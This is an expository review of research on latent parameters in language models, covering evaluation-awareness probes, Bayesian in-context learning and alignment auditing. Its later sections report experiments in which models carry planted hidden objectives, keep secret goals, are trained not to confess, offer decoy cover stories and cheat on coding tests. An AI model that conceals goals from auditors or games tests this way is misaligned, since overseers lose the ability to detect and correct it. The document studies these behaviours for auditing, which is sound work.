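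Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format from the purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from chat requests. Devbunova then tested it on chat requests rewritten as exam questions and on opening lines from a benchmark of everyday conversations. A second probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share that each probe classified as a test:

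| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a conversation benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe clearly detects the exam format. The second probe may simply have learned to recognise the sources of the texts, although Devbunova concludes that it has learned the real difference between tests and ordinary use. It correctly classified all the opening lines of everyday conversations, even though they contain hardly any sign of a test, perhaps because they came from the same collection. It could also have recognised the rewritten requests by the style of DeepSeek-V3, the language model that rewrote them.

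Noël found a similar problem with a popular set of 400 test and deployment prompts, where word counts separate the two types with an AUC of 0.993. Directions with no information about testing reached between 70% and 116% of the scores an earlier study published for this set. Noël could also make larger Qwen2.5 models look more aware of tests than smaller ones (a correlation of 0.94 with size) or less aware (−0.82) by changing only how the prompts used to compute the direction described ordinary use. A single probe score is therefore poor evidence about how well a model recognises tests.

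Steering gives better evidence that something in these directions affects behaviour, though not always as expected. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers while it read 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "test" raised the share of successful attacks by about 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by about as much. Random vectors had no such effect. The push towards "test" therefore made the model less safe, whereas the usual concern is that models behave more safely when they recognise a test.

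Results differed again when the prompt stated the purpose directly. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0%. It fell to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Perhaps both statements imply that the answer will have consequences. The result shows how models use a stated purpose, but not whether they can infer one.

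A model's output is an equally uncertain guide to what it has inferred. Heidari and colleagues tested six models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights on prompts designed to measure honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The presence of such signs was almost unrelated to the probe's reading for the same prompt, with correlations below 0.19. Yet steering towards "test" made models mention testing more, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a three-point scale. This may be partly because the researchers had computed the steering direction from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, so steering could have made the models write about evaluators without changing what they inferred.

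### Goals that training has fixed

A trained goal is more like a k stored in a network's weights than a k inferred from a single sequence. For example, an add-k network trained only on sequences that add 4 would answer 6 when given only a 2. Its prior puts all the probability on 4, so even three pairs that add 7 would not change its answer. A network that had seen 4 more often than other values in training would switch to 7 after a pair or two. A trained goal could resemble either network, as a fixed aim or as a default that the context can override. The analogy is imperfect because a prior ranks possibilities by how probable they are, whereas a goal ranks outcomes by how desirable they are.

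Ordinary probes are of little use for finding a goal that never varies, because training them requires contexts in which the goal differs. In Yan and colleagues' equation for the dice network, a constant goal would be indistinguishable from the rest of the average hidden state, μ. It might also affect only the later weights and never appear in the hidden state. Researchers would have to compare models with different training to find it. If a goal is active only in some contexts, however, they could train a probe to look for the difference between its active and inactive states.

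A model can acquire such a constant even if no training example states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none was enough to identify the hidden city by itself. When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the city's country and food, which were never mentioned in training. Presumably, connecting the code name with what the model already knew about Paris improved its predictions for all of these statements.

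The method also worked, less reliably, for hidden functions and biased coins. The coins are a clear case of pooling evidence, because it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct bias a higher probability than the alternative in 22 of 24 cases.

When Treutlein and colleagues put the training examples in the context instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city and coin tasks. The comparison is uneven, since the context held at most 200 examples and the model couldn't reason in writing before it answered. Still, it shows that a model can learn a latent parameter through training even when it can't infer that parameter from a context. Experiments on one kind of inference may therefore be weak evidence about the other. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, and GPT-4 already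 did better on every task the researchers compared.

Training can spread character traits in a similar way to facts such as a city's name, as with the models that became malicious after training on insecure code. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) give a more benign example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the exchanges involved secret goals, but the model became far more willing to reveal secret goals from its instructions. It seems to have learned a general readiness to own up, which no single example described.

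### An assistant that books only one airline

In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 has to book flights for visitors to a conference. It books American Airlines, although other flights are far cheaper. Someone who saw only the bookings could explain them in three ways. The model might have inferred that the visitors prefer American. It might be obeying an instruction. Or training might have given it the goal of promoting the airline. In this experiment the answer is known, because the instructions told the model to book only American and to keep this secret. In general, an observer would have to change one thing at a time and see whether the model still books American:

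| Change | If it is reading the user's wish | If it is obeying an instruction | If it has a trained goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that only price matters | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The instruction is absent | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| "Delta" replaces "American" in the user's messages and the instructions | Switches to Delta | Switches to Delta | Continues |
| An earlier version of the model, from before the suspected training, reads the same context | Continues | Continues | Stops |

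Real results may be less tidy, because an instruction can be weak enough for the user to override it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found this with a related task. The instructions only hinted that one airline was a sponsor, and its flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsor 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models may have inferred from the request that the user wanted impartial advice, or the table may have made the price difference hard to ignore. Either way, a reader using the first row of the airline table would have wrongly concluded that the preference came from the user's wish, when it came from an instruction.

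The explanations can also be true together. Suppose the model books American 95% of the time with the instruction and 60% without it, and the earlier version books it 20% of the time without the instruction. The log odds are 2.9, 0.4 and −1.4. The instruction then contributes 2.5 and the training 1.8, provided their effects are additive, as the effects of examples and steering were in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. If the effects aren't additive, the training might matter only when the instruction is present, and the observer would also need to test the earlier version with the instruction.

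Asking the model is quicker but less reliable. When Li and colleagues questioned the original GPT-4.1, it never admitted to a secret goal in any of their four tasks. After the training on admitting errors, its answers almost perfectly separated runs with a secret goal from runs without one (F1 score of 0.98), but it was still about as likely to carry out the goal as before. All four goals came from the model's instructions, so the result doesn't show whether a model would also reveal a goal it learned in training. A model can reread its instructions when someone questions it, but it may not be able to inspect what training did to its weights in the same way.

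Examining the model's hidden states would help only if the researchers knew what to look for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to read a model's upcoming actions from its hidden states. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the best probe identified the next action 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Such a probe might reveal that the model is about to book American, but all three explanations predict that. Editing the model's estimate of what the user wants would be more informative, because the edit should change the booking only if the model relies on that estimate.

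Even a preference that persists through every change to the context may not be a goal. American may just be the airline that the model saw most often in its training text. An observer could test this by asking the model to book a flight on a day when American has no seats. A model with only a habit should book another airline, whereas a model with a goal might suggest travelling a day later or leave the other airlines out of its list.

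## The argument from toy models to language models, premise by premise

The case for applying results about dice and add-k to chatbots rests on a chain of claims:

1. Hidden variables, such as the author, purpose and situation, shape natural text.
2. A model has to estimate these variables to predict the text well.
3. Trained transformers do estimate them and don't only copy patterns from the context.
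4. Transformers store the estimates in a compact form that researchers can read.
5. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot keeps this machinery.
6. Therefore, methods that work on toy latent parameters should also work on users, personas and goals.

The conclusion generalizes both from a small network to a large one and from a parameter like k to one like a person's purpose. Much of the best evidence concerns only the first generalization, because it comes from giving large language models toy puzzles.

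### Text as a mixture of hidden sources

The first two claims come mostly from Xie and colleagues, who built a mathematical model of text in which in-context learning follows from them. The model generates each training document by first picking a concept at random, such as the usual layout of a short biography. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. In a biography, the states might be name, nationality and occupation. The training text is a mixture of such processes, so an ideal predictor has to weigh which concept each document follows.

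Prompts differ from these documents. A prompt may follow "Albert Einstein was German" with a sentence about Gandhi, whereas a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation. Such jumps between examples are improbable in the documents and could point to the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor still finds the right answer, given enough examples, if the concepts are *distinguishable*. Concepts are distinguishable if the evidence within each example against any wrong concept exceeds the error that the jumps can introduce.

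Suppose each example supplies 0.5 units of evidence against a wrong concept, measured in natural logarithms, and a jump can cancel up to 0.3 of it. At least 0.2 remains, so after 20 examples the odds against the wrong concept have typically grown by a factor of at least e⁴, or about 55. Examples twice as long might supply 1.0 unit each, which would raise that minimum to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Longer examples therefore help even if the rule they illustrate is no clearer.

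To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a dataset called GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. Networks trained on it did better when prompts contained more examples or longer examples. This ability disappeared when all the training documents shared one concept, and also when the documents followed random transitions, although they then contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Variety in token pairs was therefore not enough without a mixture of concepts. The networks trained on GINC also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, a case the proof excludes by assumption.

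Real text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, and researchers disagree about what should replace them. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists definitions of a concept as a table of transitions, a topic or a task, and accepts as a concept any hidden information that helps in-context learning. Writers' ages and purposes do affect their words, but it doesn't follow that a model divides people up by age and purpose. It might predict equally well by recognising the style of a particular internet forum, a style that reflects a mix of age, occupation and nationality.

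The second claim holds only for variables that affect the text. Xie and colleagues show that when two concepts are too similar to distinguish, confusing them does little harm because they lead to similar predictions. Training therefore does little to make a model estimate a purpose that an author conceals well.

The GINC results also show that networks that predict familiar text almost equally well can differ greatly in how well they infer a concept from unusual text. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had losses of 1.33 and 1.35 on ordinary GINC documents. On prompts with 64 examples, which are unusual text for these networks, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%.

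### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

If transformers estimate hidden variables, their predictions should change with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test of this that needs no access to hidden states. Imagine a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A researcher could ask a language model how likely patient 51 is to recover. Or the model could first invent results for patients 51 to 99 and then make a prediction for patient 100. Invented results contain no new information about the drug, so the two predictions should agree when averaged over many inventions:

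p(patient 51 recovers | 50 results) = p(patient 100 recovers | 50 results)

This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. When the context held 50 coin flips and the model generated 25 more, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when the model generated 100 flips. In the main experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on artificial patient records written in words. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

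As they acknowledge, some failures on long sequences are unsurprising, because even a small chance of error at each flip adds up. A model with a 1% chance of error at each flip would make at least one error in 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip sequences.

The test also assumes that order doesn't matter. Suppose a reader suspects that someone occasionally swaps the coin. After a run of heads, this reader expects another head next but is less sure about the hundredth flip, when a different coin may be in use. The reader fails the test despite following Bayes' rule exactly. Topics and speakers change in ordinary text, so a language model might well have learned to expect such changes.

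In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this explanation. They gave models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. Standard Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, didn't fully explain the models' predictions. A version that shrinks the old counts slightly before adding each new flip fitted some of them almost perfectly. For example, if the counts shrink by 10% each time, a flip counts about a third as much ten flips later.

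Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' initial bias towards heads. They also found that statements such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time" had little effect on the predictions of models without instruction tuning, whereas three example flips clearly improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions. Similarly, stereotyped items sometimes influenced Gemma's user model more than a stated identity did.

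Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) also reply to Falck and colleagues, in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that the models violate Bayes' rule and measure how much worse this makes the models' predictions. An ideal predictor has a loss of 1 bit on a fair coin flip. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was only 0.020 bits per flip above the ideal. They also found that much of the sensitivity to order comes from the signals that mark each token's position in a transformer. When they restarted these signals at each example, the variation between orderings fell 21-fold, although the predictions became slightly worse.

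Qwen's small excess loss shows that it is close to Bayesian on this task, but simple counting would be too, because after 256 flips the share of heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule. With four examples and four possible symbols, Qwen was much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to raw frequencies, which give unseen symbols a probability of zero. But adding one to every count made the frequencies nearly as close to Qwen as the Bayesian prediction was. This doesn't count against a Bayesian account of the coin task, because adding one to every count is Bayesian for a coin, as it was for dice, but no similar count gives the probability that a writer is 60 years old.

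Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a more ordinary use of language models by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Starting with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

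Passing the martingale test perfectly would not rule out copying. A model that each time repeated an earlier answer chosen at random would pass, because its average prediction would never change.

### Copying as a rival explanation

The best-known copying mechanism in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. These heads form suddenly during training, around when models get better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that induction heads drive in-context learning in general.

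Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging a model from learning to copy. They trained two models with about a billion weights each on the same text. They ignored one model's errors on every token it could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens, which was 32% of all tokens. That model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at continuing repeated random sequences.

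Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require knowledge from outside the context, such as naming the capital of Egypt after five examples with other countries. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the copying-averse one 19.5%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers removed examples containing the right answer, the copying-averse model rose to 22.1%, while the ordinary model fell to 15.1% because part of its success had come from copying.

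So a model can learn to infer a task from examples with much less copying ability than usual. The evidence is limited because both models were weak, with at most about 6% accuracy on translation, and the training reduced copying without eliminating it. But it still counts strongly against the view that in-context learning is only copying.

Models can also copy meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy whole words as units of meaning and help models translate. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated. If a user writes "je suis marin", the meaning-copying heads might carry the meaning "sailor" into an English reply. Doing so takes more than matching tokens, but much less than inferring that the user is a sailor from a remark about night watches.

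### Coins and people in the same models

Researchers need to test the same models on coins and on people to find out whether those that handle coins well also handle people well. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, on both. In the coin task, the models received up to 100 flips, one at a time, and predicted the next. Small models often stayed too close to even odds, while large ones often moved too far towards certainty.

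In the task about people, a user rated up to 50 films, one at a time. Labels replaced the films' titles, so the models couldn't use what they knew about cinema. The prompt described four types of user by their average rating for each film. The models had to say which type the user was and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers compared both answers with the exact Bayesian ones, using a distance of 0 for identical distributions and 100 for distributions that don't overlap:

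| Model | Distance from the ideal, user type | Distance from the ideal, predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The large models were better at identifying the user and worse at predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use what they infer. The table may exaggerate this failure, because the ideal predictor had the spread of each type's ratings, whereas the models had only the averages. A model that put nearly all its probability on the rating closest to the average would therefore score badly even if it had identified the right type.

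The experiment supports a limited version of the third claim, since large language models can work out a user's type from ratings alone. It also shows that the results for coins don't transfer to users in detail. The large models were too confident about the next flip but gave the user's true type less probability than the ideal predictor did, so a correction fitted to their errors with coins would have made their estimates of users worse.

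### Many hidden variables and no list of them

The fourth claim is that models store their estimates compactly. Chlon and colleagues provide good evidence for this with coins. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of prompts with different numbers of heads and copied a small part of the hidden state from the first prompt to the second. This moved the second prompt's scores for the two possible answers 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's, while copying random parts had almost no effect. A large language model can therefore keep a compact, usable record of a toy parameter. Some toy parameters can't be stored this way, however. In the bracket language, for example, no fixed vector can represent the hidden string.

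People have many attributes, which makes compact storage harder. The dice network used a shape with one corner for each die. Thirteen user attributes with two values each have 8,192 combinations, and a shape with a corner for each combination would need 8,191 dimensions, but the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096. A model could instead keep a separate estimate for each attribute, using only 13 numbers, but it would lose the connections that evidence creates between attributes.

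Suppose half of all patients are seriously ill, half exaggerate, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that every patient reports "the worst pain ever" except those who are neither ill nor exaggerating. When a patient reports it, three equally likely combinations remain, so the probabilities of serious illness and exaggeration are each 2/3. If the reader then learns that this patient never exaggerates, the probability of serious illness should rise to 1. A reader who had kept only the two separate probabilities would have no reason to change the estimate for illness.

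Samanta and colleagues tested a problem of this kind by having a language model play patients who reported their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest model tested gave about 0.80 probability to the right reporting style. Yet the models' errors in judging how urgent the case was hardly changed during the conversation. Several models did better when the researchers wrote the model's own guess about the style into the prompt, so those guesses contained useful information that the models had not fully applied. Other errors were unrelated to style, since even with accurate patients the models wrongly classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

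Nobody knows which possibilities a language model considers, either. Xie and colleagues assume that they include the right concept. In their coin-flip study, Bigelow and colleagues had to assume a set of hypotheses, such as random flipping and a few repeating patterns, to stand in for GPT-3.5's own. In the dice experiments, the researcher chooses the possibilities and builds the training data from them, but when a model infers something about a person, the researcher's list may not match the model's. The persona coefficients have the same problem. Probes for stated attributes also did poorly on natural conversations, so a form that is readable in one kind of text may not be readable in another.

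The fourth claim is therefore well supported for a coin's record of heads and tails, but much less so for a whole person. The steering experiments on users suggest that a single attribute may still have a usable direction in the hidden states, but a set of such directions isn't a full posterior over people.

### Training for reward

The first three claims concern a model that learns to predict text. Developers then train chatbots further, which changes what the ideal output is. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

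Suppose the context leaves a 70% chance that a user wants a short answer and a 30% chance that they want a long one. An ideal text predictor would produce short answers 70% of the time. If the model instead gets one point whenever it picks the length the user wants, always answering briefly scores 0.70 points on average, while keeping to the 70–30 split scores only 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). The model still has to know which length is more likely, but not whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9.

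Rewards can also favor keeping a finer estimate. If the model can ask the user a question for a small penalty, it needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to decide whether to ask. If the reward depends on a rating from a human or automated judge, reinforcement learning may even strengthen the model's estimate of what that judge rates highly. So whether training keeps an estimate probably depends on the rewards used, and may differ between latent parameters.

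The evidence so far is mostly about outputs. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after post-training, as well as research that traces overconfidence to reward models that favour confident answers. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coin flips. But overconfident answers don't prove that a model has lost its estimate, because the hidden state could still encode a probability of 0.7 that the last layers turn into near certainty. Persona vectors from early in pretraining also still steer finished chatbots, so some of the relevant structure survives post-training.

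Additional training can also make a model more consistent. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to keep their early answers in line with their later ones, which reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

*Martingale Score* (2025) tests models that reason in writing before they answer, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It checks whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes during reasoning. If a model that starts at 0.7 reliably ends at 0.9, it should have started at 0.9. Running this test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether rewards make belief updates less Bayesian, but not whether the hidden states still contain a usable estimate.

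Reinforcement learning can also give a model a goal of its own. The argument doesn't cover such a goal because it isn't a latent parameter of the context.

### Steering by optimising the posterior

The conclusion is that methods from toy problems should work on real ones. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, developed a method that depends directly on the idea of a latent posterior. They want to find prompts that make a transformer behave in a specified way, so that testers can discover bad behaviour before users do. Searching all possible prompts is impractical. Baker and colleagues instead look for a prompt that shifts the posterior towards latent parameters that produce the behaviour. If u(z) is how much of the behaviour one expects under the value z, the quantity to maximise is

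Σ u(z) × p(z | prompt)

For a network trained on coin flips, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 samples of z, the coin's bias, from the network's implied prior, using the procedure of Aswadi and colleagues.
2. Calculate u(z) for each sampled bias.
3. Choose a mix of ones and zeros for the prompt, and reweight the samples by how probable such a prompt would be under each bias. Adjust the mix until the weighted average of u(z) stops rising.
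4. Turn the best mix into an actual prompt.

A prompt of six ones is 64 times as probable under a bias of 0.8 as under a bias of 0.4, so it shifts the posterior strongly towards 0.8. After the first step, the search doesn't need to run the network, and the same samples can be used for any behaviour.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on small transformers trained on coin flips or two-symbol Markov chains, with continuations of only four tokens. They compared it with GCG, a standard method that uses the network's gradients to change a prompt one token at a time. The new method usually came closer than GCG to the best possible result when the aim was to imitate a given Markov chain. When the aim was to produce balanced brackets, one version of the new method found the best six-token prompt in every run. But with 50-token prompts, GCG's prompts produced balanced brackets 61% of the time,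 and the new method's only about 2%.

A likely explanation for the 2% is that the method found the right chain but the wrong last token. A long run of alternating brackets leads the network to keep alternating. If the prompt ends with an opening bracket, the continuation will start with a closing one and can't be balanced. So steering the posterior alone may not be enough.

Several things would have to change before the method could work on personas. It requires the network to follow the posterior formula, which Baker and colleagues expect real transformers to do "at best loosely". It also has to read each latent parameter off generated text, which works for a coin's bias but not for a persona. Finally, it can't steer towards a persona it has never sampled, so it could miss rare ones. If a dangerous persona appears in one of every 100,000 texts that the model generates freely, 5,000 samples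 have only a 5% chance of including it.

Baker and colleagues interpret jailbreaks that assign a persona in much the same terms as the persona selection model. But people discovered such jailbreaks without calculating a posterior, so their success doesn't validate the method.

### Analogy, shared mathematics and shared mechanism

Stronger conclusions require more of the argument to be true. The weakest conclusion is the analogy that a language model responds to clues about a person somewhat as a small network responds to clues about k. This requires only that hidden variables shape text and that the model's output changes sensibly with the clues. The analogy can suggest experiments, such as comparing models trained on insecure code that users requested with models trained on insecure code they didn't request, but it can't justify trusting a particular probe.

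*Shared mathematics* is the stronger conclusion that the same equations for priors and evidence predict both systems. To support it, researchers need to fix the list of possible values in advance, measure how strongly each clue counts, and then predict the response to new combinations of clues. The formula for the persona selection model is too permissive for this. With coins, language models come fairly close to meeting the standard. For personas, the equation that Bigelow and colleagues published in 2025 predicts how examples and steering combine, but they had to refit its constants for each model and persona. For users, a researcher could measure the effects of miso soup and of a stated identity separately, then predict their combined effect.

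*Shared mechanism*, the strongest of the three, means that a language model stores its estimate in the same kind of structure as the small network and that its later layers use the estimate in the same way. To establish this, researchers would have to find the structure, overwrite it with a chosen estimate and obtain the output which that estimate implies. For a chatbot, they would have to do this in the fully trained model, after any reinforcement learning. The experiment by Chlon and colleagues meets part of this standard for coin flips in Qwen. Experiments on users and personas meet less of it, because nobody can calculate how far an edit should move the output.

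Researchers could trust a method that works on dice to work for users too, without retesting it, only if the two cases share a mechanism. The method might still work without a shared mechanism, since a direction computed from examples can steer a model even if nothing in the model resembles a posterior. But researchers would then need to check its effects in the setting where they plan to use it.

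## What reading latent parameters could add to an audit

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours. Auditors can question the model, watch it work and, if its developer allows, search its training data or examine its hidden states. Reading a latent parameter from those states is worth the trouble only if the result could change a decision:

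| What the auditor reads | What it could reveal | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's belief about its user | Whether another user would get a different answer | Whether to retrain the model or block the attribute's influence |
| Its current persona | Whether it has drifted from the Assistant | Whether to interrupt a conversation or repeat a test |
| The intent it attributes to the user | Whether refusals depend on a judgement that users can manipulate | Whether to add safeguards that ignore intent |
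| Its belief that it is being tested | Whether it behaved well because of the test | Whether to count the test result |
| An objective it doesn't disclose | Whether good behaviour serves another aim | Whether to release the model |

The undisclosed objective is the hardest latent parameter to read, because a goal fixed by training may never vary between contexts. It is also the one that most auditing experiments study.

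### One planted objective and four teams

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, would rate highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this objective in two stages. The researchers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that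 it was doing so.

Leaving out five biases helps test whether a model has 47 separate habits or aims for high scores, since only aiming for high scores would give it a reason to act on the other five.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that succeeded on this model did so by helping auditors trace its odd behaviour to the training data that caused it.

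People can play such a game only once, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data.

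One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into a few active components that people can often label. It helped the agents only when its training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that it was mainly a complicated way to search for those documents. A model that acquires an objective by accident may not have been trained on any such documents.

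### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on a single model can't establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive replies alone or a stricter method that also penalised confessions. The combinations gave 56 models.

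The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in each condition. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
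| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, mostly because the agent seldom used them well.

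The value of tools that use hidden states depended on how the model had been trained. The next table gives their average effect compared with chat alone, in percentage points:

| Source of the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stricter training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | about 0 | −3.8 |

These tools therefore helped with the easiest models but hindered the agent on the hardest. Steering towards honesty, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. On the models with demonstrations and stricter training, however, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

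Some individual results were much better than the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. In the version trained on documents and given the milder training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about hidden states. With the best output-based tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

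Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the hidden-state tools helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. This technique also reads a latent parameter, in a sense, because the invented users show what kind of user the model's training made likely.

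The benchmark measures a tool and an agent together, so the agent can be the reason for a low score. One audited model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the agents a good clue by pointing to competitive programming, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far weaker than the best current models, and a stronger one might have followed the clue. Any hidden-state tool still has to beat plain questioning and its variants.

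### Training a model to confess

Auditors can also try to make questioning work better. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors, and the trained model nearly always admitted to a secret goal when it had one. It falsely confessed to one in at most 1% of the runs where it had none.

Knowing the content of a goal is more useful than knowing only that it exists, so Li and colleagues split each goal into three details and questioned the model about each run in ten sessions. They counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of them. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none.

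The researchers also tested whether a cover story would defeat the method by adding a decoy to the instructions, an innocent-sounding goal that the model could confess to if it let slip that it had one. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed as many true details as before. It mentioned the decoy in 10% to 32% of sessions. The decoy weakened a rival technique much more. In that technique, the researchers started Claude Sonnet 4's answer with words like "My secret objective is". Claude revealed every detail when there was no decoy, but adding one cut the share by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks, and Claude mentioned the decoy in nearly every session.

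The trained model may confess its goal partly because the training made it less obedient in general, since its instructions told it to keep the goal secret. When a user's request conflicted with the instructions, the model followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of its candour. An auditor could avoid the side effect by leaving the working model unchanged and questioning a trained copy about the working model's transcripts. This approach still beat the original model by a wide margin, but decoys then became effective. All these goals came from instructions, not from training.

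### Persona vectors as monitors

A monitor based on hidden states can run during an ordinary conversation, whereas questioning interrupts the model's work and depends on what the model will disclose. One simple example uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a verbal description of a trait. An automated procedure uses the description to generate contrasting examples and computes the vector from them. The monitor then measures how far each new hidden state lies along the vector, which takes little enough computation to do for every token.

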